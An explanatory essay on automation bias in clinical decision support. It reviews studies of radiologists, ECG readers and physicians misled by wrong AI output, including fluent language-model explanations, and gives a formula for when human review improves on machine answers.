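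Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings didn't affect any patients. The experiment is strong evidence that radiologists at every level can be misled, but a hospital can't use it to predict how often that will happen. A lower error rate would give radiologists fewer chances to be misled, but it might also make them less watchful and so more likely to miss any given error.

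### Cancers without a mark

The radiologists in Dratsch's study had a wrong suggestion they could question. Earlier research on computer-aided detection, software that began marking suspicious spots on mammograms well before modern AI, shows what can happen when the software makes no suggestion.

Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*. Twenty readers with access to the software's output and 19 without it decided whether to recall each of 60 women for further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the output was wrong for half of those cancers. The readers with the software caught fewer cancers on average, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. These were omission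 errors, in which readers with the software were less likely to act on evidence that was on the film.

Readers can reasonably give a missing mark some weight. Suppose software marks 90 of every 100 images with cancer and 50 of every 100 without. Cancer images then go unmarked 10 per cent of the time and healthy ones 50 per cent of the time, so a missing mark cuts the odds of cancer to a fifth of what they were. In Alberdi's test a missing mark meant much less, because the software's output was wrong for so many of the cancers. Readers who relied on it as they would on ordinary screening films were using a signal that the researchers had weakened. This makes the size of the effect a poor guide to practice, although it doesn't explain the effect away.

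A missing mark may also affect good and poor readers differently. In *How to Discriminate Between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The original study had found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis took account of how difficult each cancer was and how well each reader distinguished cancer from healthy tissue, and found two opposite effects:

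- For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers, most of which it had detected.
- For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on 15 relatively difficult cancers.

On those figures, a typical weaker reader would find about 0.7 more of the 45 easy cancers, while a typical stronger reader would miss about 2.2 more of the 15 difficult ones. A plausible reason is that the software mostly marked cancers that a strong reader would have found anyway. The marks would then help her little, and she could miss difficult cancers if she took a missing mark as a sign that nothing was there. The marks would help a weaker reader more because she overlooks some easy cancers, and she would lose fewer difficult ones because she was less likely to find them in the first place.

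The finding for strong readers is based on only six people, whom the researchers identified after the fact. If their high scores were partly luck, some of the decline would have occurred without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues called the analysis exploratory, and its best use is as a reason to check for such effects instead of relying on averages.

It also seems to conflict with Dratsch's result, in which experience gave some protection. But experience differs from skill at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and the errors also differed. Experienced radiologists may be good at rejecting a wrong suggestion because they can compare it with the image, yet have no particular protection when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Taib's experienced readers fit this pattern, since they dismissed many false marks but lost nearly half their detections when the AI missed a cancer.

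*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis of community practice in which the older software did not improve screening accuracy and made some measures worse. It also notes that the software produced many false marks, which may have led radiologists to ignore it.

### A diagnosis printed on the tracing

Electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, have included computer interpretations for decades. The machine usually prints its diagnosis on the same page as the tracing, so a doctor may read the diagnosis before studying the tracing.

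In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003), Theodore Tsai, Douglas Fridsma and Guido Gatti had internal medicine trainees read electrocardiograms with and without the computer's interpretation. Correct interpretations raised the share of findings the trainees identified correctly from 53.1 to 68.1 per cent. Incorrect interpretations lowered the share from 56.7 to 48.3 per cent, but this drop was not statistically significant.

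A second comparison isolates the influence of the wrong interpretations. Trainees who saw a wrong interpretation agreed with it 67.7 per cent of the time. Trainees who hadn't seen it still made the same mistake 34.6 per cent of the time, presumably because those tracings were misleading for people as well as for the computer. So about half of the agreement reflected errors that the trainees would have made anyway. A hospital that only counted how often its doctors agreed with wrong output would therefore overstate the software's influence.

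In *Misdiagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (2004), Frank Bogun and colleagues examined what happened to 382 real patients whom a computer had wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. Many patients with the condition take blood thinners, which carry a risk of serious bleeding. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary blood thinners and heart-rhythm drugs.

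These were everyday decisions with real consequences, so the study avoids the main weakness of the laboratory experiments. The doctors caught about three-quarters of the errors, far better than Dratsch's radiologists did. But the study had no comparison group, and some of the doctors who accepted the diagnosis might have made the same mistake from the tracing alone.

### How often a right answer is lost

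The clearest sign of automation bias is a person changing a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice. Researchers call this a negative consultation, and to detect it they need a record of the person's initial answer. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies. In the studies of clinicians that reported the rate, negative consultations occurred in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. The rate was 7 per cent in Aubreville's pathology experiment, published in 2026.

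Such percentages depend on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a clinician reads 100 cases and the advice is wrong in 20. She would have been right on her own in 14 of those 20, but she abandons her right answer in seven. That is 7 per cent of all cases, but half of the 14 in which wrong advice could have misled her. A low rate across all cases could therefore mean that the clinician is careful, or that she is careless but the software is rarely wrong.

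Goddard and colleagues also pooled results from several studies and found that wrong advice from decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians got 30 per cent of such cases wrong without advice, they would get about 38 per cent wrong with wrong advice.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise the review as finding that experience and confidence in one's own decision reduced reliance on the machine, while a disposition to trust, heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure increased it. In Aubreville's results, time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent but appeared to make them more severe, so a count of overturned answers would not have shown the change.

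### Explanations drawn on the image

If a clinician could see that the software had based its answer on the wrong part of an image, she might be able to reject that answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across the United States. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

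Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it, three using output from a standard model and three using output from a systematically biased one. One version of the biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model's highlights could fall on parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis.

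| AI output shown | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

With explanations, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about two points less, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out modest protection. Even with explanations, clinicians were still much less accurate than they were without the model.

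A highlight shows where the model's answer came from, but the clinician still has to judge whether that area is relevant. She may find a reason why it could be. We can't tell from Jabbour's experiment whether clinicians did this, ignored the highlights or failed to understand them. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that visual or written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti reach a similar conclusion and favour explanations that prompt people to check the answer for themselves. Fluent written reasoning from language models can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

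The break-even formula for cockpit displays also applies here. Without explanations, clinicians gained 2.9 points with the standard model and lost 11.3 with the biased one, so a tool that behaved like the biased model for more than about 20 per cent of patients would do more harm than good overall. That average would hide who was being harmed. In a hospital with few patients over 80, a model that misjudges this age group can stay well below the 20 per cent threshold and still mislead clinicians about nearly all of those patients.

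### When the finding is right

Most of these experiments used far more wrong output than a clinic would see. This was an efficient way to study errors, but it gives a misleading picture of the tools' overall value, because correct advice often helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues describe a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since unaided accuracy is unlikely to be as low as 10%), while wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

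Randomised trials with patients show smaller but more dependable gains. Sánchez reviews one trial of 685 patients in which software that marked suspicious growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Sánchez suggests that such tools work well because they point to a specific spot that the doctor can check with little effort. No trial has tested that explanation, but it fits the contrast with Jabbour's experiment, in which checking the AI's answer meant redoing most of the diagnosis.

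The strongest favourable evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, which is the usual practice. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

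In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, radiologists could see the software's risk score from the start. Marks on suspicious areas were available only for mammograms scoring 8 to 10, about 30 per cent of the total, and radiologists read each image without the marks before turning them on. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

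Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do in the AI group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers, those found after a clear screening result and before the next round. This outcome is the most likely to reveal harm from omission errors, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss may surface later as an interval cancer.

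| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The MASAI trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 per cent. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". It reports the counts correctly (82 interval cancers against 93) but gives a stronger impression than the statistics support.

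The extra detections are also difficult to interpret. Per 1,000 women, screening found 1.4 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may have been found at the next screening round anyway, in which case earlier treatment could help. Some may never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

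MASAI might seem to contradict the laboratory experiments, but it asked a different question. Dratsch and Taib studied what individual radiologists did when the software was wrong. MASAI compared two complete screening procedures, and its results combine every case in which the software helped with every case in which it misled someone. The conditions were different too:

| | Dratsch and colleagues | Taib and colleagues | MASAI |
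|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the output | Researchers posing as an AI | Commercial software | Commercial software |
| Errors | 12 of 40 suggestions, by design | 14 of 40 cancers missed, by design | Whatever occurred in ordinary screening |
| What the radiologist saw | A suggested category | Marks with suspicion scores | A risk score, then marks on the riskier images |
| Safeguards | None | None | Second reader for the highest scores, meetings for difficult cases |
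| Consequences for patients | None | None | Recall or a clear result |

Reading the images without marks may have protected the radiologists' judgment, but the reading was not independent, because they already knew the risk score. A low score could have reassured them in the way Gommers described. Earlier studies of the same software found that 87 to 90 per cent of cancers detected at screening had a score of 10, but only 45 per cent of interval cancers did. More than half of the cancers most likely to be missed would therefore go to a single radiologist, who would know from the score that the image was not in the highest risk group.

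There was no sign that the interval cancer rate rose, as it should have if low scores had made radiologists seriously careless. This is the best available evidence that omission errors need not outweigh the benefits in a well-designed programme. Such errors may still have occurred, because better detection among women with high scores could have offset extra misses among women with low scores, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

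MASAI also tested one program at a single reading centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists. Ciurescu and colleagues combined MASAI with two other prospective trials and estimated that AI raised cancer detection by 13 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 17 per cent decrease to a 55 per cent increase. England launched a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

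## When the interpretation comes as fluent text

The software in the mammography experiments produced marks, scores and categories, while a language model produces paragraphs. A paragraph can point to the wrong answer, just as an outline on a scan can, but it also gives reasons for that answer, leaves out some facts and often recommends what to do next.

### Finding, diagnosis and advice in one passage

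Suppose a language model attaches this note to the head scan: "Crescent of fresh blood along the left side of the brain, 8 mm thick, in a patient who fell yesterday and takes warfarin. Most likely an acute subdural haematoma. Refer urgently to neurosurgery." The note combines a selection of facts, an interpretation and a recommendation in 33 words.

Designers of older displays could separate these stages. They could give pilots a status display without a command display, which let Sarter and Schroeder compare how much harm each caused when it was wrong. A radiologist who wants only the facts from the note also gets the diagnosis and the referral. Developers can restrict a model to describing findings, but a physician who asks a general chatbot an open question will usually receive findings, a diagnosis and a recommendation together.

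The stages also mix within a single phrase. "Crescent of fresh blood" reads like a description of the scan, but the scan shows only a bright crescent, and calling it fresh blood is already most of the diagnosis. A radiologist can tell an outline drawn over a scan from the scan itself, but can't tell observation from interpretation in a sentence just by how it looks.

Selection is even harder to see. Suppose a patient's record contains six relevant facts, three that each double the odds of a haemorrhage and three that each halve them. A reader who starts from even odds and considers all six ends at even odds. If she instead reads a note that mentions only the three supporting facts, she ends at 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. She would find no mistake by checking each statement in the note against the record, so to discover the problem she would have to look for what the note leaves out.

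Sánchez similarly contrasts laboratory analysers and monitors, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, with AI systems, whose interpretations enter the clinician's deliberation directly. Checking a written diagnosis, unlike checking a mark on an image, takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. A busy reviewer therefore has a motive to judge the text by something easier to assess, such as whether its reasons sound sensible.

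### The same prediction with and without an explanation

Researchers need to hold a bare answer constant to find out what prose adds to it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone also got predictions from an image classifier, which was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

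One group saw only the classifier's prediction and a confidence level. Other groups also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the classifier, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. The classifier made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for it, right or wrong.

| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
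|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations drew people towards the classifier's answer whether it was right or wrong. The gain from correct predictions and the loss from incorrect ones were both roughly 50% larger than with the bare prediction. If the explanations had helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, the loss would have shrunk. After statistical adjustment, the extra loss was 4.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so the added harm could be small.

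Written explanations still produced the best average result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the classifier was usually right. In the table, explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would improve the average unless the AI erred in more than about 42 per cent of cases. A developer who looked only at averages would choose written explanations, even though they lowered accuracy most on the two photographs where people needed their own judgment.

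The explanations relied more often on criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly than on invented signs of disease, which were rare. In one case the classifier misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation given was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A lay person can see the asymmetry in the photograph and feel that she has checked the diagnosis, even though she doesn't know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical. Lay participants also trusted low-quality written explanations more than low-quality heat maps or similar images when the prediction was correct.

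The researchers asked 153 primary care physicians to do a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues concluded that they were resilient. Xu explains the contrast in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, by saying that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas for a novice the explanation may become part of the evidence.

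That is plausible, but the experiment gives it only weak support. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have scored zero both times. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, is better evidence that expertise matters.

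The physicians also gained less from written explanations than from the bare prediction (17.7 points compared with 25.8), though the difference was not statistically significant. However, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations than with no AI. A reviewer who knows when she is unsure can ask for a second opinion, a benefit that an accuracy score would not measure.

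### Whether fluency itself misleads

Xu's experiment shows that a written explanation can make lay people defer more, but not which feature of the explanation has this effect. The text added reasons, length and a particular tone to the prediction, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident.

The style of fluent text may itself encourage people to defer to the system. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) discuss chain-of-thought text, the intermediate steps that a model generates before its final answer. Such text resembles a person's account of her own thinking, with phrases about weighing evidence or revising an assumption, but it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. They think this resemblance makes the system seem able to take over a judgment. They do not claim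 that step-by-step text necessarily increases deference, because the reader must also believe that the system is better placed to judge than she is.

They also point out that people learn how far to trust a machine by seeing whether it is right. If a washing machine shows the wrong finishing time, its owner finds out the same day and stops relying on the estimate. A doctor who accepts a machine's plausible explanation may wait weeks to learn whether the diagnosis was right, if she ever does. Until then she has only the text to go by, and she may read it as she would a colleague's remark, expecting that people assert only what they believe or have evidence for.

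Judging text by its style can be sensible when the writer is a person, since a muddled referral letter may well come from a colleague who has not thought the case through. Style is informative only to the extent that better writing accompanies better answers. If a model's wrong explanations are as well written as its right ones, the quality of the writing does not help the reviewer judge whether an answer is correct.

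All this makes it plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but direct evidence is missing. Sánchez, reviewing the clinical literature to August 2026, describes the concern as plausible and "not tested directly" in the studies the review found. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports the warning that fluent output may encourage premature acceptance, and attributes it to viewpoint and survey papers. None of the experiments described here varied the quality of the writing while keeping its content the same.

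Isolating the effect of fluency would mean writing a polished and a clumsy version of every explanation, with identical facts and reasons, and counting how often readers followed the mistakes in each. Expressed certainty would need a separate comparison, because it is part of the content. "This is a melanoma" and "this may be a melanoma" can be equally fluent, but they make different claims, and readers should respond to that difference.

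### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models to explain their outputs. A trial with 101 American radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. Each radiologist assessed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short patient description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologist typed in a diagnosis.

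One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4 output in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

| Format | Average length | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
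|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and override the model's errors.

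The model's own accuracy complicates this conclusion. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it argued step by step, in 15 when it gave a short answer, and in 13 when it gave a ranked list, counting only the first entry. If correct advice on a single case raised the share of radiologists who got it right from 30 to 90 per cent, their average over the 20 cases would rise by 3 points, a large part of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step arguments over short answers.

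Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this confound in two ways. They first ran a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step format still had an advantage. They then kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, and the advantage disappeared. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0 per cent of the time with step-by-step arguments and 95.8 per cent with ranked lists.

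They fairly object that this restriction also removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and scores that high suggest GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. The comparison therefore shows that the format mattered little when the answer was correct, but not whether reasoning helps radiologists catch errors.

The figures for wrong diagnoses bear on that question more directly, and they barely support the researchers' explanation. Radiologists followed wrong step-by-step arguments about as often as wrong short answers. Reading three times as much text did not make them noticeably better at spotting mistakes. It didn't make them more gullible either, which counts against the idea that longer, more reasoned arguments always increase automation bias.

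When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists who were shown its step-by-step arguments accepted it 91 per cent of the time if the explanation was also correct and 94 per cent of the time if the explanation contained errors. If they had been checking each step, they would probably have accepted the diagnosis less often when the explanation contained errors. The errors may have been irrelevant to the diagnosis, or the radiologists may have compared the diagnosis with the image and paid less attention to the reasoning.

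The ranked list gave the worst result. Fluency and length are poor explanations, because GPT-4 wrote all three formats and the list was only slightly longer than the step-by-step argument. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so the radiologist chooses among them and stops thinking of others. They cite research in which people using fault trees (diagrams of the ways a system can fail) tended to overlook causes that the diagram omitted.

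But that may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, and in three of them the right one was lower on the list. Radiologists who chose the first entry in those three cases had also been shown the correct answer, so the ranking seems to have mattered as well as the options. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in each format, with seven errors in the list, five in the short answer and four in the step-by-step argument. Radiologists might have made some of the list's mistakes anyway.

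### Physicians who could ignore the advice

Unlike the radiologists in Spitzer's trial, who saw GPT-4's output for every case, physicians with a chatbot can choose whether to consult it and what to ask. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Blinded graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

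Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent when the researchers gave it the cases directly, but they used a prompt they had refined beforehand, while the physicians had to write their own.

These physicians could consult a model that did much better than they did, yet their scores hardly moved, which suggests that fluent text is not always persuasive. They may have asked poor questions, or kept to their first diagnosis and dismissed good suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not test either explanation. A person can err by anchoring on their own answer and rejecting correct advice, as well as by anchoring on the machine's answer and accepting wrong advice.

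*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

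| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups had the same advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole raw difference comes from the other three and is twice as large there. On that assumption, physicians whose advice contained a planted error named the right diagnosis first about 62 per cent of the time in the other three cases, compared with about 90 per cent for physicians whose advice was unaltered.

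Even so, they would have resisted wrong advice more often than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did, perhaps partly because they could choose whether to consult GPT-4o. About 70 per cent of the participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the physicians presumably never read the errors. Among those who read them, the effect was probably larger than the average.

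No group in this trial worked without AI, so the difference between groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. Physicians in Goh's study scored 74 per cent without a model on a similar kind of rubric, but they worked on different cases, so that figure can't serve as a baseline. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in this trial from wrong advice, but there was no untrained group to show how much the training helped.

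The trial is good evidence that wrong written advice misleads trained physicians. NEJM Clinician presents the result as evidence of a "fluency trap", but both groups received advice from the same model and differed only in whether that advice was correct. To support a conclusion about style, the trial would have had to give some physicians the same errors in another form.

In Goh's trial, physicians had to question the chatbot to get an interpretation, while in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, they were offered finished recommendations. A ready-made answer may be easier to accept, whether right or wrong, than one that takes effort to obtain. This is only a hypothesis, because the trials also differed in their physicians, cases, training and models.

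### An assistant that follows the consultation

A written case gives the physician all the facts at the start, but in a real consultation she has to find them by asking questions, and a language model can now influence that stage too. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a system that transcribes the conversation and displays possible diagnoses with brief reasons, questions to ask and examinations to perform. It runs on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which use a library of clinical guidelines. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

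Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which also ran on GPT-4o. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly assigned each consultation to take place with or without the assistant. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three submissions in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent of those without it. Their first choice was also right more often with the assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

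The assistant also ran unseen during the consultations without AI, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it submitted the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for those who could not. About 70 per cent of what looked like obedience was therefore agreement that would have happened anyway.

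The remaining difference of 17 points had a confidence interval from −3 to 37 points, so the experiment neither establishes over-reliance nor rules out a large amount of it. The rate of shared mistakes was probably high because the assistant worked from the conversation. If a physician didn't ask about a key symptom, neither she nor the assistant got the answer.

The evidence a physician collects could also depend on the assistant when it suggests the questions. If it favours a wrong diagnosis and suggests asking about symptoms that fit, the patient's answers may appear to confirm that diagnosis. The physician would have collected this misleading raw data herself, but the assistant would have influenced which data she collected. Analysing the questions that physicians asked after a wrong suggestion would show whether this happens.

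An exploratory analysis found that the assistant helped most with difficult cases and lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the easiest quarter. This finding should be read cautiously because Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty by how often physicians without the assistant had failed, based on an average of only about three such consultations per case. A case in which these physicians happened to do well would count as easy and would then tend to look worse with the assistant, even if the assistant had no effect.

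Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. An automated classifier could tell the notes apart little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. These comparisons would probably have revealed wholesale copying, but they might not have revealed occasional acceptance of a wrong assessment, particularly if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed.

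### What newer models change

All these trials used models from the GPT-4 family, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and 2024. Current models are much more capable and should produce fewer wrong explanations of cases like these, so the total harm in the older trials is a poor guide to the present. This affects Qazi's result less, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. Better models make such errors rarer, but learned carelessness may make physicians less likely to notice them.

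Making a model more accurate does not determine how it responds to questions it still cannot answer. In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu warns that developers have largely optimised generative AI to give a coherent response every time, and that a fluent answer can hide uncertainty. The danger depends on how often a model gives a guess instead of "I don't know".

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 24 wrong answers and declines the rest, so about 29 per cent of its 84 answers are wrong. The second gives only two wrong answers, so about 3 per cent of its 62 answers are wrong. The fact that the second model answered at all is therefore strong evidence that its answer is correct, much stronger than for the first model, though both models' answers may read equally well. How far a reviewer can reasonably rely on a confident paragraph depends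 on the model that wrote it, and the reviewer cannot tell which model that was from the paragraph alone.

Conversations with language models can also shift people's opinions. Evidence about deliberate persuasion does not apply directly to a radiologist reading an explanation, because a diagnostic assistant is not instructed to persuade anyone. But explaining becomes more like persuading when a developer asks a model to justify an answer that is already fixed, as in Xu's experiment, where GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever the classifier had predicted.

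## When human review improves on the machine's answer

Human review improves on simple deference, or accepting every machine answer unreviewed, when the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. A reviewer who misses most of the machine's mistakes can therefore still be worth having if she rarely changes a right answer, and one who catches most of them can still make the results worse if she changes too many answers that were already right.

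### The break-even accuracy

Let *p* be the share of cases that the machine gets right. The reviewer puts right a share *g* of its errors and spoils a share *h* of its right answers. (This *g* is unrelated to the one in the cockpit formula.) The right answers after review are those she left alone plus the errors she repaired:

accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

Under simple deference, accuracy is just *p*. Review beats that only if she repairs more errors, (1 − *p*)*g*, than she spoils right answers, *ph*. Rearranging gives the test:

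*p* < *g* / (*g* + *h*)

Suppose a reviewer repairs 44 per cent of the machine's errors and spoils 10 per cent of its right answers. Her review improves accuracy only if the machine's own accuracy is below 0.44/0.54, or about 81 per cent. If the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, she repairs 4.4 of its 10 errors but spoils 9 of its 90 right answers, and accuracy falls to 85.4 per cent. If it is right in 70, she repairs 13.2 errors and spoils 7 right answers with the same skill and care, and accuracy rises to 76.2 per cent.

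When the machine is very accurate, it matters more that the reviewer leaves right answers alone than that she catches errors. A reviewer who spoiled one right answer in ten would lower the accuracy of any machine that was right more than 91 per cent of the time, even if she repaired every error. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and she repairs 44 per cent of its errors, she improves accuracy only if she spoils fewer than about one right answer in 225. Training her to be more suspicious could therefore backfire, because it is likely to raise the share of right answers she spoils (*h*) along with the share of errors she repairs (*g*).

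### Experts who flagged errors and kept their own scores

The rates in that example come from an experiment in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which describes an AI judge that scores teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos without the AI. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores. The researchers had planted 26 wrong scores, each at least two points away from the AI's real score. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had tampered with it.

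If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the correct scores. They seldom revised their own ratings, doing so 21 per cent of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17 per cent of the time when it was correct. This makes some sense, since an expert who distrusts the AI's score has no obvious reason to change her own.

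It does complicate the example, which uses these rates and treats every flag as a correction. An expert who rejects the AI's score falls back on her own, which may also be wrong. The median expert's unaided scores were about as far from the panel's consensus as the AI's (0.87 points against 0.85). If only half the flagged errors led to a right answer, *g* would be 0.22 and the threshold would drop to about 0.69. Some false alarms may also have been harmless, which would push the threshold back up. The figure of 0.81 illustrates the method and is not an estimate for teaching videos.

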